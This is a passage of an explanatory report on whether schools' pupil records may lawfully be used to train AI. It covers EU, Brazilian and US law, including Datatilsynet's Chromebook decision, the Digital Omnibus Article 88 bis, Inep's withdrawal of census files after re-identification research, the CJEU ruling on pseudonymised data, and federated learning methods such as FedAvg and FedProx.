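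Datatilsynet ordered the municipalities to comply by 1 August 2024 and gave three ways to do so. The municipalities could stop the data from reaching Google for those purposes, Google could stop using it for those purposes, or the Danish parliament could pass a clear enough law. KL, the municipalities' association, then reported changes to the agreement with Google that ended the disputed uses, and the schools kept their Chromebooks. Datatilsynet also had doubts about Google's long chain of subcontractors, and at its request the EDPB issued an opinion in October 2024 on what controllers must know about such chains.

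The decision's reasoning applies to training a model for a new feature, because that is a way of developing the feature, though the decision was not specifically about machine learning. The decision also places the duty on the public body, so a Danish municipality breaks the law if it lets a supplier train on its pupils' records without authority to hand them over, even if the supplier has a good argument for legitimate interest.

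The Austrian case was about pupils' access to their own data. In June 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed two GDPR complaints about Microsoft 365 Education. A pupil had asked Microsoft what data it held on her, and Microsoft referred her to her school, which knew little about what Microsoft did with the data.

In October 2025 the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, found that Microsoft had violated the pupil's right of access and had used data from the service for its own purposes. It ordered the company to give her full access, explain phrases such as "business modelling" and "internal reporting", and clarify whether her data had gone to LinkedIn, OpenAI or Xandr, an advertising company that Microsoft owns. It also found that the school and the education ministry had failed to inform her properly. Microsoft maintained that the product met data protection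 standards. In January 2026 the authority upheld noyb's second complaint, finding that Microsoft had placed tracking cookies on the pupil's device without consent, and gave the company four weeks to stop.

The two Austrian decisions matter here because pupils can make little use of the right to object if they cannot find out who uses their records. The decisions also undermine suppliers' common defence that the school, as controller, has to answer every question. Neither decision found that Microsoft had trained a model on the pupil's data.

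### The reform: Article 88c and Article 88 bis

The law on training may change. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have added an Article 88c to the GDPR, allowing controllers to rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. They would still have had to show necessity, pass the balancing test and provide safeguards. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object among these safeguards. The existing right to object in Article 21 is weaker, because a controller can continue if it has compelling grounds.

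The EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, favoured the article if the law added safeguards. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) compiled in March, Latvia objected that provisions for a single technology undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states rejected the article in the Council in April. For a time, only a recital, part of a law's explanatory preamble, recognised AI development as a legitimate interest. Industry groups replied in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital gives businesses too little certainty. According to Tar's *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026), a compromise of 3 September restored a provision on legitimate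 interest.

The Council of the EU, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after ambassadors had discussed an earlier compromise without adopting it. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, identifies the text as document 14756/26. The provision on AI is now Article 88 bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes what it would do:

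- A controller may process personal data to develop and operate an AI system or model on the basis of legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), without consent.
- The balancing test remains, because it is part of Article 6(1)(f).
- Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis.

A separate exception covers sensitive data that end up in training data incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception could cover a pupil's essay that happens to mention an illness, but it would not cover the health column in a dropout file, because that column is there by design.

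The Council's main arguments are cost and competitiveness. In a statement that White quotes, Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister whose government chaired the talks, said the changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that his colleague Helen McEntee added that they would maintain high standards of privacy. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, supports the Commission's version, arguing that legal uncertainty has held back European AI development.

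Article 88 bis may not remove much uncertainty. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *Digital Regulation* that regulators already accept that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. Companies nevertheless find this legal basis hard to use, probably because of the necessity and balancing tests, which the article would leave in place.

None of this is law yet. Negotiations can't start until Parliament adopts its own position, which it plans to do in February 2027, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The two members in charge of the file had more than 1,500 amendments to work through, and they disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right EPP wants deregulation so that European companies can use more data.

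### Would the reform open school records to AI companies?

The European Trade Union Committee for Education (ETUCE), which represents teachers' unions, published *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) on 23 September in response to a leaked draft. It predicts that education technology companies will be able to exploit pupils' and teachers' data for commercial AI, and it makes three legal points. First, the Council had removed the Commission's safeguards for children, data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. Second, the ordinary balancing test has no safeguards specific to education, and countries apply it differently. Third, a law that names AI development as a legitimate interest could create a presumption that such training is valuable, which would tilt the balance against pupils.

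The complaint about missing safeguards is partly out of date, because the October text refers to the right to object. But this is the existing right in Article 21, so companies could still refuse some objections that the Commission's version would have required them to accept. The other removals matter less than the statement suggests. Data minimisation and the duty to inform people are general GDPR rules that already apply to AI training. The Commission's version gave children's interests particular weight in the balance, as Article 6(1)(f) does, but did not fully exclude children's data.

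The prediction about school records is too broad. Because public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest for their tasks, a public school could not use Article 88 bis to justify handing records to a supplier. It would still need authority in national law, which the Danish municipalities lacked. As Cornelißen describes it, the provision also does not release a processor from its instructions. A company that holds attendance files for fifty public schools would therefore have a firmer legal basis for its own training, but still no right to take the files for that purpose.

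ETUCE's concern is better founded where no public body controls the company's access to pupils' data. A private school can rely on legitimate interest to share data. A company that sells a homework app directly to families is the controller from the start, and so is a supplier for any data it lawfully collects for its own purposes. In these cases, whether the data use is lawful depends mainly on the balancing test, and a presumption in favour of AI could decide a close case.

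The Omnibus's provisions on scientific research may matter as much for schools as those on legitimate interest. The Council supports a new definition of scientific research and some exemptions for it, The Brussels Times reports. Under the GDPR, research is already presumed to be compatible with the purpose for which a school collected its data. If the final definition is broad enough to include commercial product development, a company could argue that this presumption covers its training, which would remove one of the school's reasons for refusing. The company and the school would each still need their own legal basis. The Council's proposed Article 25a, on coded records, would keep processors within the GDPR.

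The privacy organisation noyb makes a stronger claim than the unions. It argues in *AI* (2026) that the text makes processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful and that commercial interests would generally prevail over fundamental rights, which it calls "digital expropriation". Two accounts of the text contradict the claim that such processing would be automatically lawful. Cornelißen finds that the balancing test survives, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Article 6 remains the legal basis, with a right to object. A company would still have to show that it needs the data, and it could lose the balancing test.

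noyb is on firmer ground about the safeguards. It points out that the articles the Council refers to, Article 21 on objections and Article 24 on a controller's general duties, would apply even without the reference. For training that relies on legitimate interest, this is right. The reference could add something only where a controller uses a legal basis to which Article 21 does not normally extend, such as a contract. It is also reasonable to expect some effect from the recognition itself, since a court may hesitate to find that pupils' rights outweigh an interest that the legislature has just endorsed. How large that effect would be is a guess until courts have applied the article.

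### What unlawful training can cost

Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a regulator can fine a developer that unlawfully trained a model on personal data, restrict the processing for a time, or order the developer to erase the records it used unlawfully. If those measures are not enough, the regulator can order it to erase the whole training set or the model itself, provided the order is proportionate. Fines for breaking the GDPR's basic rules can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Brazil caps its fines at 2 per cent of a company's Brazilian revenue and 50 million reais per infringement, and its regulator, the ANPD, can also order deletion.

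Whether anyone can go on using an unlawfully trained model depends, under the opinion, on what the model contains and who uses it. Three situations cover most cases:

- The developer keeps using a model that contains personal data. The lack of a legal basis for training may make the later use unlawful too, and regulators decide this case by case.
- Another organisation uses such a model. It must make an appropriate check on whether the developer trained it lawfully, including where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation.
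- The developer has made the model truly anonymous. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training does not affect its later use.

If the fifty schools buy a finished dropout model, their duty to check includes asking which pupils' records the company used and on what legal basis. The rule on anonymous models is generous to developers, since a company could train a model unlawfully and still benefit from it. However, regulators can still punish the unlawful training, and it is difficult to determine whether a trained model is anonymous.

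Having to delete a model is a much bigger loss for some companies than for others. A dropout model with a few thousand parameters takes little time to retrain, so a company can replace it if it still has enough lawful records. A tutoring model trained over years on answers from hundreds of schools is harder to replace. Companies have a practical reason to label each record with the school it came from. If only one school had no authority to share its records, the company can then remove those records and retrain, whereas a company that can't separate them may lose everything.

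US regulators have ordered such deletions. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms built with data from Kurbo, a diet app for children. The best-known order in education came in May 2023 against Edmodo, an online platform where teachers set work and messaged their classes. The FTC accused Edmodo of collecting data from children under 13 without valid parental consent, using it for advertising, and leaving schools and teachers to comply with the law on its behalf.

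The settlement imposed a penalty of 6 million dollars, which the FTC suspended because Edmodo could not pay. It also required Edmodo to delete any models or algorithms developed with children's data that it had collected without parental consent or school authorisation, and banned it from using children's data for advertising. Edmodo had closed its US service in 2022, so the order probably had little effect on its business. The order matters as a precedent, because other school suppliers may also have to delete models trained on such records, as well as the records themselves.

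### Rules and contracts in the United States

The Edmodo case was brought under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires parental consent before online services collect data from children under 13. The FTC lets a school authorise the collection in place of the parents, but only for an educational purpose and not for other commercial uses. COPPA covers what a service collects online from the child, but not the attendance file that a school uploads, which falls under FERPA, the federal law on educational records.

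The FTC revised its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of it. The new rule requires separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In its explanation of the rule, the FTC said that disclosing children's data to train or develop AI is not integral. The rule also forbids companies from keeping children's data indefinitely.

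This is clearer about AI than anything in the GDPR, but it covers only disclosure to others. It does not directly settle whether a tutoring company may train its own model on answers it already has. In 2024 the FTC proposed a formal exception for data collected with a school's authorisation, which would have let suppliers use the data to improve the authorised service. It left the exception out of the final rule because the Department of Education was planning changes to FERPA. The older guidance on educational purposes therefore still applies, and suppliers have to judge for themselves how much product improvement it covers.

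FERPA regulates suppliers through the schools, which may share records with a supplier without parental consent if it does work that staff would otherwise do, handles the records under the school's direct control, and uses them only for the authorised purpose. If a supplier discloses records improperly, the Department of Education can bar the school from giving that supplier access for at least five years.

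State laws can be more permissive about using pupils' data to improve a service. California's student privacy law, in force since 2016, bans targeted advertising and the sale of pupils' data but expressly allows a supplier to use the data to maintain, develop and improve its own service. Datatilsynet refused to let Danish municipalities share data for much the same purpose. A supplier with customers in both places would need different training sets or would have to apply the stricter rule everywhere.

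Contracts fill some of the gaps in US law. A district can forbid a supplier to train on its records, and if the supplier breaches that term, the district can bring a claim without proving a COPPA violation. Large districts can negotiate such a clause more easily than small ones, which usually have to accept the supplier's terms. In September 2026 Microsoft also made an agreement with the American Federation of Teachers, a national union, as Education Week reported. A union is not the controller of a school's records and does not normally sign its software contracts, so a district that wants enforceable limits on training still needs them in its own contract. The agreement also does not bind other suppliers. In December 2026 the union's president, Randi Weingarten, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also called for public rules on privacy for AI in classrooms in *AI Is in the Classroom.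 Privacy Rules Should Be Too* (2026), and warned that "the window of opportunity is closing".

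## Can student records be made anonymous and then pooled freely?

Neither the GDPR nor the LGPD applies to anonymous data. If the fifty schools could make their pupils' files anonymous, they could combine them, publish them or give them to a software company without needing a legal basis. Deleting the names does not make the files anonymous. Until 2022 Brazil published records without names on about 50 million students a year, and researchers showed that someone who knew a few ordinary facts about a student could usually find that student's record.

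### When data count as anonymous

Under recital 26 of the GDPR, data are anonymous if nobody can identify the people in them by any means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. These means include singling out, which is isolating one person's record in a file. Whether someone is reasonably likely to use a means depends on cost, time and the available technology. Article 4(5) defines pseudonymised data as data that nobody can attribute to a person without additional information that the controller must keep separately, such as a list matching codes to names. Recital 26 treats pseudonymised data as information about identifiable people.

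The LGPD has a similar test. Under Article 5, data are anonymised if nobody can identify the person they describe using reasonable technical means available at the time. Article 12 exempts such data from the law unless someone has reversed the anonymisation using only their own means or could reverse it with reasonable effort. What counts as reasonable again depends on cost and time. The LGPD defines pseudonymisation only in Article 13, on public health research, but the data protection authority, the ANPD (2022), considers it a useful safeguard in any field.

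Brazilian authorities differ on how strictly to read the test for anonymity. The Controladoria-Geral da União, the federal comptroller's office, expected Brazil to follow a European opinion from 2013 and concluded that a dataset is not anonymous if anyone could re-identify even one person in it. The ANPD wants the assessment to rest on evidence and realistic scenarios, and rules out speculation about improbable or very expensive attacks. A large file in which a few unusual students could be re-identified would fail the comptroller's test but might pass the ANPD's.

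### How three details single out a student

Suppose two colleges delete the names from their records and publish the rest:

| Record | Date of birth | Course | College | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 March 2004 | Nursing | North | Yes |
| 2 | 14 March 2004 | Nursing | South | No |
| 3 | 14 March 2004 | Law | North | No |
| 4 | 2 July 2004 | Nursing | North | No |
| 5 | 2 July 2004 | Law | South | No |
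| 6 | 2 July 2004 | Law | South | No |

Ana was born on 14 March 2004 and studies nursing at North. Her date of birth, course and college each match three records, and any two of these facts together match two. Only record 1 matches all three, so someone who knows these facts can learn from it that Ana has a disability. Facts like these, which do not name a person but help to single them out, are called quasi-identifiers.

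Records 5 and 6 have the same three details, so nobody can tell which belongs to Bruno, who was born on 2 July 2004 and studies law at South. But neither student has a disability, so the table still reveals that Bruno has none.

A common safeguard is k-anonymity, which requires every combination of quasi-identifiers to occur in at least *k* records. In this table *k* is 1. Publishing only the year of birth leaves *k* at 1, because record 2 is the only nursing student at South and record 3 is the only law student at North. If the colleges also delete the college column, *k* rises to 3, but the table still shows that none of the law students has a disability, and a developer can no longer compare the two colleges.

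### The attacks on Brazil's education censuses

Inep, which runs the censuses, had removed names and identity numbers from its files and given each student a code that stayed the same from year to year. In *Privacidade e Transparência no Setor Público*, Queiroz and Motta had found the anonymisation in one Inep database unsystematic and ineffective. Inep then asked a team from the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG) to look for weaknesses.

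*Flexible and scalable privacy assessment for very large datasets* (Alvim, Fernandes and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's methods. Some Inep officials believed that the large number of students would protect each one. When the researchers found their own relatives in the files, these officials dismissed it as a fluke, so the team measured the risk across the whole dataset.

Alvim and colleagues classify attacks into twelve kinds by the attacker's goal, target and files. The attacker may want to learn whether a person is in the dataset, which record is theirs, or a sensitive fact about them. The target may be one person or as many people as possible, and the attacker may have one year's file or several.

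The team measured success in two ways. One is the share of students for whom the attacker can be certain. In the small table, the three details identify four of the six records with certainty and reveal everyone's disability status. The other is the chance of guessing correctly for a student picked at random. If $n$ records fall into $G$ groups with identical quasi-identifiers, and group $j$ has $m_j$ records, the chance of picking the right record is

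$$\sum_{j=1}^{G} \frac{m_j}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{m_j} = \frac{G}{n}$$

The small table has five groups, so the chance is 5 in 6, compared with 1 in 6 for someone who knows nothing about the student.

For the 2018 school census, which had 48.2 million students after the team removed duplicate entries, it tried all 2,047 combinations of eleven quasi-identifiers. The whole run took 40 hours on one machine. These are some of the results for attackers who want to be certain:

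| What the attacker knows | Records identified | Disability status revealed |
|---|---|---|
| School | 99 students | 5.9 million students |
| School, day and month of birth | 30.92% | 95.35% |
| School, full date of birth | 81.13% | 99.31% |
| School, full date of birth, gender, city of residence | 90.43% | 99.67% |

Each of the 99 students in the first row was the only pupil listed at their school, in some cases only because the team had removed duplicates. Most of these schools provided specialised education or were in rural, indigenous or *quilombola* areas (home to communities descended from people who escaped slavery), so the risk falls disproportionately on minorities.

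Only 2.44 per cent of students have a disability, so an attacker who always guesses "no" is right 97.56 per cent of the time. Knowing a student's school and full date of birth raises this to 99.69 per cent. *A novel reconstruction attack on foreign-trade official statistics* (2022) cites the higher number without this baseline, which makes the gain look much larger than it is. The attack is still serious, because wrong guesses fall from 2.44 to 0.31 per cent of students. This means the attacker misses at most about one in eight of the students with disabilities.

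Students are easier to identify when several years of files are linked. In a made-up example with ten students, Alvim and colleagues give the attacker each student's gender and grade. With one year's grade, the attacker can learn the disability status of six students, and with the next year's grade as well, eight. In the real census, an attacker who knew a student's city, school and stage of education could identify 1.44 per cent of the 2014 records with certainty. Adding the files for 2015 to 2017, which were linked by permanent codes, raised this to 36.31 per cent, or about 18 million students. Dropout models often need to follow the same students for several years, so a developer cannot simply remove that link.

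The Controladoria-Geral da União summarises the team's separate results for higher education. In the 2018 census of 10.8 million students, the day of birth, year of birth and course code together singled out 38.87 per cent of students. Adding the month of birth raised the figure to 79.20 per cent, and using all eleven details raised it to 97.22 per cent.

The comptroller's office points out that these percentages assume the attacker already has detailed information. To re-identify 97.22 per cent of the students, an attacker would need a list of 10.5 million named people with all eleven details for each. This makes mass re-identification much harder than it appears from the figure, but it does little to protect an individual student from someone who knows them. A classmate may know a student's birthday and course, and an employer may have both on a CV. Alvim and colleagues give the example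 of a job agency that uses two candidates' CVs and the census to estimate that one has a 30 per cent chance of having a disability and the other 5 per cent. The agency could discriminate based on these estimates without being certain about either candidate.

### Inep withdraws its files

On 17 February 2022 Inep's lawyers advised that the LGPD did not allow publication if outsiders could re-identify students. The next day Inep took more than ten datasets offline, according to Moreno's *Da transparência à opacidade*, a report for the transparency organisation Open Knowledge Brasil. The datasets included the two education censuses, the national secondary-school exam (Enem) and the national assessment of basic education (Saeb). Inep had consulted nobody outside Inep and explained its reasons only after protests.

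On 31 March it began publishing what it called simplified files. The new school census file has one row per school, with totals such as the number of pupils. The files on individual students, teachers and classes were not restored.

The UFMG team had not studied the Enem data, but Inep's staff proposed removing details from them too. They recommended replacing ages with age bands and deleting each candidate's school, towns of birth and residence, and requests for special assistance. One reason was that schools had complained about errors in their published results, which suggested that schools could recognise their own pupils. The staff admitted they could not guarantee that the reduced file would satisfy the LGPD.

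The 33 organisations that protested argued that Inep did not need consent, because its censuses met a legal obligation and served public policy. They expected re-identification to be rare and said Inep had not shown any harm from it. Iede's *Análise empírica sobre a supressão dos microdados do Censo Escolar* (2022) argued that Inep could have adjusted some variables to reduce the risk drastically, or even to zero, without withdrawing the files. A drastic reduction is plausible, but Inep could plausibly have reached zero only by removing most of the roughly 90 details on each student.

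Federal prosecutors sued on 4 May to have the files restored. Data Privacy Brasil's *Workshop LGPD e microdados* recounts their argument that identifying an exam candidate would take unreasonable effort, because the candidate would need to have an open social media profile that listed their home town, age and school. This is a fair point about strangers, but an employer who already has the candidate's CV would not need the profile.

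The Controladoria-Geral da União accepted that the census files were not anonymous, but did not think this justified withdrawing them. It found no complaint or report of harm in the documents it examined, and told Inep to weigh the public interest in the data against the risks to students. If the public interest outweighed the risks, Inep should restore the old files. Otherwise it could reduce the risks, for instance by registering users or making them sign an undertaking.

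The ANPD took a position between the two in its technical note of 17 May. It agreed that Inep had a legal basis for publishing and that the LGPD does not require data to be anonymised before they are published or shared by public bodies. But Inep was not entitled to keep using the old format, because the principle of necessity still limited what it could publish. The ANPD told Inep to write an impact report before deciding, and suggested different versions for the public and for researchers. It said that data that could expose someone to discrimination should stay out of public files, or be available only in a secure environment if a public policy required them. It also noted that Inep had treated confidentiality as an ethical and methodological requirement of its surveys since before the LGPD.

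So the LGPD prompted the withdrawal, but neither authority thought the law required it. Another Brazilian agency, the statistics institute IBGE, still publishes records on individuals. In August 2026 it released records from the 2022 population census, with precautions against new technology that could break confidentiality (Índio do Brasil, 2026, *IBGE divulga microdados do Censo com cuidados para preservar sigilo*). Those records cover only the sample of households that answered a longer questionnaire, so an attacker looking for a neighbour cannot be sure the neighbour is included. The school census includes nearly every student.

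Even totals can reveal something about individuals. If a grade has only one pupil and the school reports one pupil with a disability in that grade, the total reveals that child's disability. *A novel reconstruction attack on foreign-trade official statistics* argues that attackers could re-identify some students from school totals, though with less success than from individual records. Its experiment used trade statistics, so it does not show how many students would be at risk.

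Researchers who use Saeb results to imitate training across schools need to know which pupils belong to the same school, and a fictitious school code shows this as well as a real one. They can check the file's data dictionary to see which kind it uses. A fictitious code prevents a direct look-up, but if the file also gives the school's town, type and size, someone may be able to identify it from the public list of schools.

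### Secure rooms

The student files still exist, and approved researchers can use them through Sedap, Inep's protected data service. Sedap began as a secure room that Inep set up in its Brasília headquarters in 2014. Applicants must explain in writing the scientific purpose or public interest of their project. They can then work with the full databases, including identifiers, which lets them follow students over time and link databases.

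The main drawback is travel. According to Moreno, by the end of 2024 there were five rooms outside Brasília: three in São Paulo, one in Belo Horizonte and one in the state of Paraíba. The North and South of the country had none. Inep had also promised an online platform, but in February 2025 it was still available only for internal testing.

Sedap is a poor substitute for public files for a journalist or small organisation that wants to check the government's figures. For machine learning, though, it shows that Brazil responded to re-identification by controlling access to a central database rather than breaking it up. A university can analyse the whole country's records in one place under the LGPD. Sedap is less useful to the state department in the running example, which wants to give current pupils a tutor as well as study past ones.

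### Could the fifty schools make an anonymous file?

The fifty schools could publish anonymous statistics, such as their combined dropout rate for each age group, if the groups are large enough. A file for training a good model is much harder to make anonymous. The Concordia dropout data had 48 variables per student, and a combination of 48 values is almost certain to be unique. Someone who knows a student could use many of these variables to identify the student's record, since a teacher may remember a grade and a parent may know about a grant.

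The schools could replace exact values with broad ranges, delete unusual students' records or remove columns until every record resembled several others. But this removes much of the detail that the model would learn from, and it affects small schools and minorities most. Tutoring logs are even harder to make anonymous, because the order and times of a few hundred answers are nearly unique, so anyone with another copy of part of a log could recognize it. Adding random noise or generating artificial records may be a better compromise, though each has its own drawbacks.

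In practice, a detailed pool of student records with names replaced by codes is pseudonymised, and the schools must treat it as personal data. Using codes still helps the schools, because a thief or curious employee learns less from the file and the project is easier to justify in an impact assessment. In 2025, the EU Court of Justice addressed whether such data are also personal for a company that receives the file without the key linking codes to names.

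### The ruling in EDPS v SRB

The case arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. It sent some of the comments to Deloitte, its valuer, with random codes in place of names. Only the SRB could link the codes to the commenters, according to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. Some commenters complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed, but the EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision.

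The Court of Justice set that judgment aside on 4 September 2025 and sent the case back. The press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) gives three findings:

- A personal opinion relates to its author, and a regulator does not have to analyse its content, purpose or effects to establish this.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. Coding can prevent a recipient from identifying the people concerned, and for that recipient they are then not identifiable.
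- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's position when it collects them. The SRB could identify the authors, so it had to inform them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

The case concerned the regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does, so the ruling also matters for schools. It confirms the "relative approach", under which the same file can be personal data for one organisation and not for another.

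The relative approach does not help much when records are published. When Inep put its files online, anyone could obtain them, including people who knew the students. A file that is anonymous when held by one isolated company may no longer be anonymous once it is published.

The Council's negotiating position of October 2026 on the Digital Omnibus would write part of this into the GDPR as Article 25a. As Cornelißen describes it, pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party who cannot identify the people in it. If that party passed the data to someone who can, the transfer would again count as processing personal data. Processors would always remain subject to the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board would explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice. The Commission had wanted to change the definition of personal data, and Cornelißen sees the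 article as bringing back part of that plan.

### A company that receives coded records

Suppose the fifty schools are in an EU country. They replace the pupils' names with random codes, keep the keys and send the records to a software company. If the company trains the department's dropout model under instructions, it is still a processor despite the codes, because it handles the records on behalf of schools that can identify every pupil. Article 25a would make this clear.

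The ruling could make more difference if the company wants the records for its own product. In that case, they are personal data for the company only if it has reasonable means to identify pupils, which depends on the columns and on what else the company can obtain. If it also runs the schools' attendance app, it has names and dates of birth and can match the two files with a few lines of code. The records are then personal data for the company, even if it promises never to match them. A company with no other pupil data might receive only age in years, marks and number of absences, without the school or any dates. If it cannot reasonably identify anyone from these, the records are not personal data for it.

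That company could train its model without a legal basis of its own and would not have to answer objections from parents. The schools would still need a legal basis and a compatible purpose for sending the records, because they can identify the pupils and are therefore disclosing personal data. They must also tell families that the company will receive the records. Replacing names with codes would not have given the Danish municipalities the authority they lacked.

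The company may later gain the means to identify the pupils, for example by buying another firm that holds their names. And if it returns a risk score for each code so that the schools can offer help, the scores are personal data for the schools, because they have the keys that link codes to pupils. A dropout service has to link its predictions back to pupils at some point so that teachers know whom to help.

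The ruling does not apply to Brazilian law. A Brazilian company could make a similar argument from Article 12 of the LGPD, which refers to reversing anonymisation with one's "own means". But Article 12 also covers data that could be re-identified with reasonable effort, and the comptroller interprets this to include re-identification by anyone. Unless the ANPD or a court adopts the relative approach, a Brazilian company that receives coded pupil records should treat them as personal data.

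## How can schools train one model without sharing their records?

Schools that can't make their records anonymous can use federated learning, which leaves the records where they are and moves the model instead. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), to train models on people's typing and photos without copying these to a data centre. They called each participant a client. In education the client is usually a school, but it can also be a pupil's device.

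### One round of training

Suppose the state department runs the server for the fifty schools' dropout model. Training then goes as follows:

1. The server chooses starting values for the model's parameters and sends them to every school.
2. Each school trains the model on its own pupils' records, usually going through them several times.
3. Each school sends back its changed parameters, the model update.
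4. The server averages the updates into a new shared model.
5. The server sends out the new model and the next round begins.

The cycle stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the model is good enough. A server working with thousands of phones usually picks a random selection for each round, but with fifty schools it can include them all. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, a guide from the European Union (2025), also describes a version without a server, in which clients exchange parameters directly.

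The standard way to average is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which weights each school by its number of records:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of schools, $n_k$ is the number of records at school $k$, $n$ is the total, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the value that school $k$ returns. Suppose three schools with 200, 300 and 500 records return 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 for one parameter. The new shared value is

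$$0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.41$$

The server does the same for every parameter. An unweighted average would be 0.37. Weighting gives every record the same influence, so a small school with unusual pupils has little effect on the result.

Averaging parameters works only if the schools start each round from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. Averaging their parameters produced a bad model when the networks started from different random values, but when they started from the same values, the averaged model did better on the full training data than either network alone.

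If every school took one training step per round, using all its records, federated training would give the same result as central training, because the weighted average of the schools' corrections is the correction that the pooled records would produce. But this takes many rounds, which is a problem for phones with slow or expensive connections. FedAvg reduces the number of rounds by having each phone or school take many steps before it sends back its correction. In one of the digit-recognition experiments, this cut the number of rounds needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy from 626 to 18.

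FedAvg reduced the number of rounds by much less when the clients' data differed. In another version of the experiment, most clients had examples of only two digits. Training with one step per round took 483 rounds, while FedAvg took 173 with its best setting and 1,000 with its worst.

### Why different schools pull the model apart

Suppose the parameter $w$ sets how much absences raise a pupil's predicted risk of dropping out. At a city school, pupils who miss many days often drop out. At a rural school of the same size, many pupils miss weeks at harvest time and then come back, so absences there do not predict dropping out.

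Training searches for the value of $w$ with the lowest loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Suppose the city school's loss is $(w-2)^2$, which is lowest at 2, and the rural school's is $4w^2$, which is lowest at 0. The rural loss rises faster as $w$ moves away from its best value because absences vary more at that school. On the pooled records, the best value would be 0.4.

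If both schools train until they reach their own best values, they return 2 and 0, and the server averages these to 1. The same thing happens in every later round, so the shared value stays at 1. This problem, called client drift, gets worse with more training between rounds because each school moves closer to its own best value.

Real schools differ in many ways at once. Yang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *FedCD*, point to pupils' ability at admission, course schedules and resources. They used FedAvg to train a model that estimates which concepts a pupil has mastered, with five schools from the ASSISTments tutoring data as clients. The model was much less accurate at the school whose pupils gave the fewest correct answers than at the others. A department that checks only the average across schools could miss this gap, even though the pupils at that school may need help most.

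### FedProx and other remedies

FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, penalises a school for moving far from the shared model. Each school minimises

$$h_k(w) = F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w^t\rVert^2$$

where $F_k$ is the school's ordinary loss, $w^t$ is the shared model at the start of the round, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\mu$ is 0 and nothing else changes, this is FedAvg.

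Take the city school again, with a loss of $(w-2)^2$ and a shared value of 0. It now minimises $(w-2)^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}w^2$, which is lowest where $2(w-2) + \mu w = 0$, so it returns

$$w = \frac{4}{2+\mu}$$

With $\mu = 0.1$ the school returns about 1.90, almost the same as without the penalty. With $\mu = 2$ it returns 1. If the rural school also uses $\mu = 2$, the shared value settles at about 0.77, closer to the pooled optimum of 0.4 than FedAvg's 1. A larger $\mu$ would bring it closer still, but training would take more rounds.

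FedProx also lets slow clients send back unfinished work, whereas FedAvg systems often drop clients that miss the deadline. In tests where nine in ten clients could not finish in time, Li and colleagues found that FedProx raised accuracy by 22 percentage points on average. Some of this gain came from using the unfinished work, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty alone would help schools whose computers finish on time. The penalty could also slow training when the clients' data were similar.

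Evidence from education is less encouraging. Tertulino and Almeida compared FedAvg with four versions of FedProx on their tutoring data, treating each student as a client, and the AUCs differed by at most 0.003. Local training settings, such as the number of passes over the data, mattered more. The median client had only nine training examples, so the result may not carry over to whole schools. Tertulino used 50 schools as clients, chosen at random from those with at least 20 records, and ran FedProx with $\mu = 0.1$ and five passes per round. That experiment did not include a FedAvg run, so it is unclear whether the penalty helped.

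Another remedy is to share only part of the model. In Yang and colleagues' system, schools send the server the parameters that describe the exercises. They keep the parameters that describe their pupils and those that turn this information into predictions. This suits a tutoring platform on which all schools use the same exercises. In a simpler version for predicting dropout, each school could keep its own constant $b$ in the logistic regression formula and share the other parameters. The model could then account for a school's high or low dropout rate, but it would still give absences the same weight at every school.

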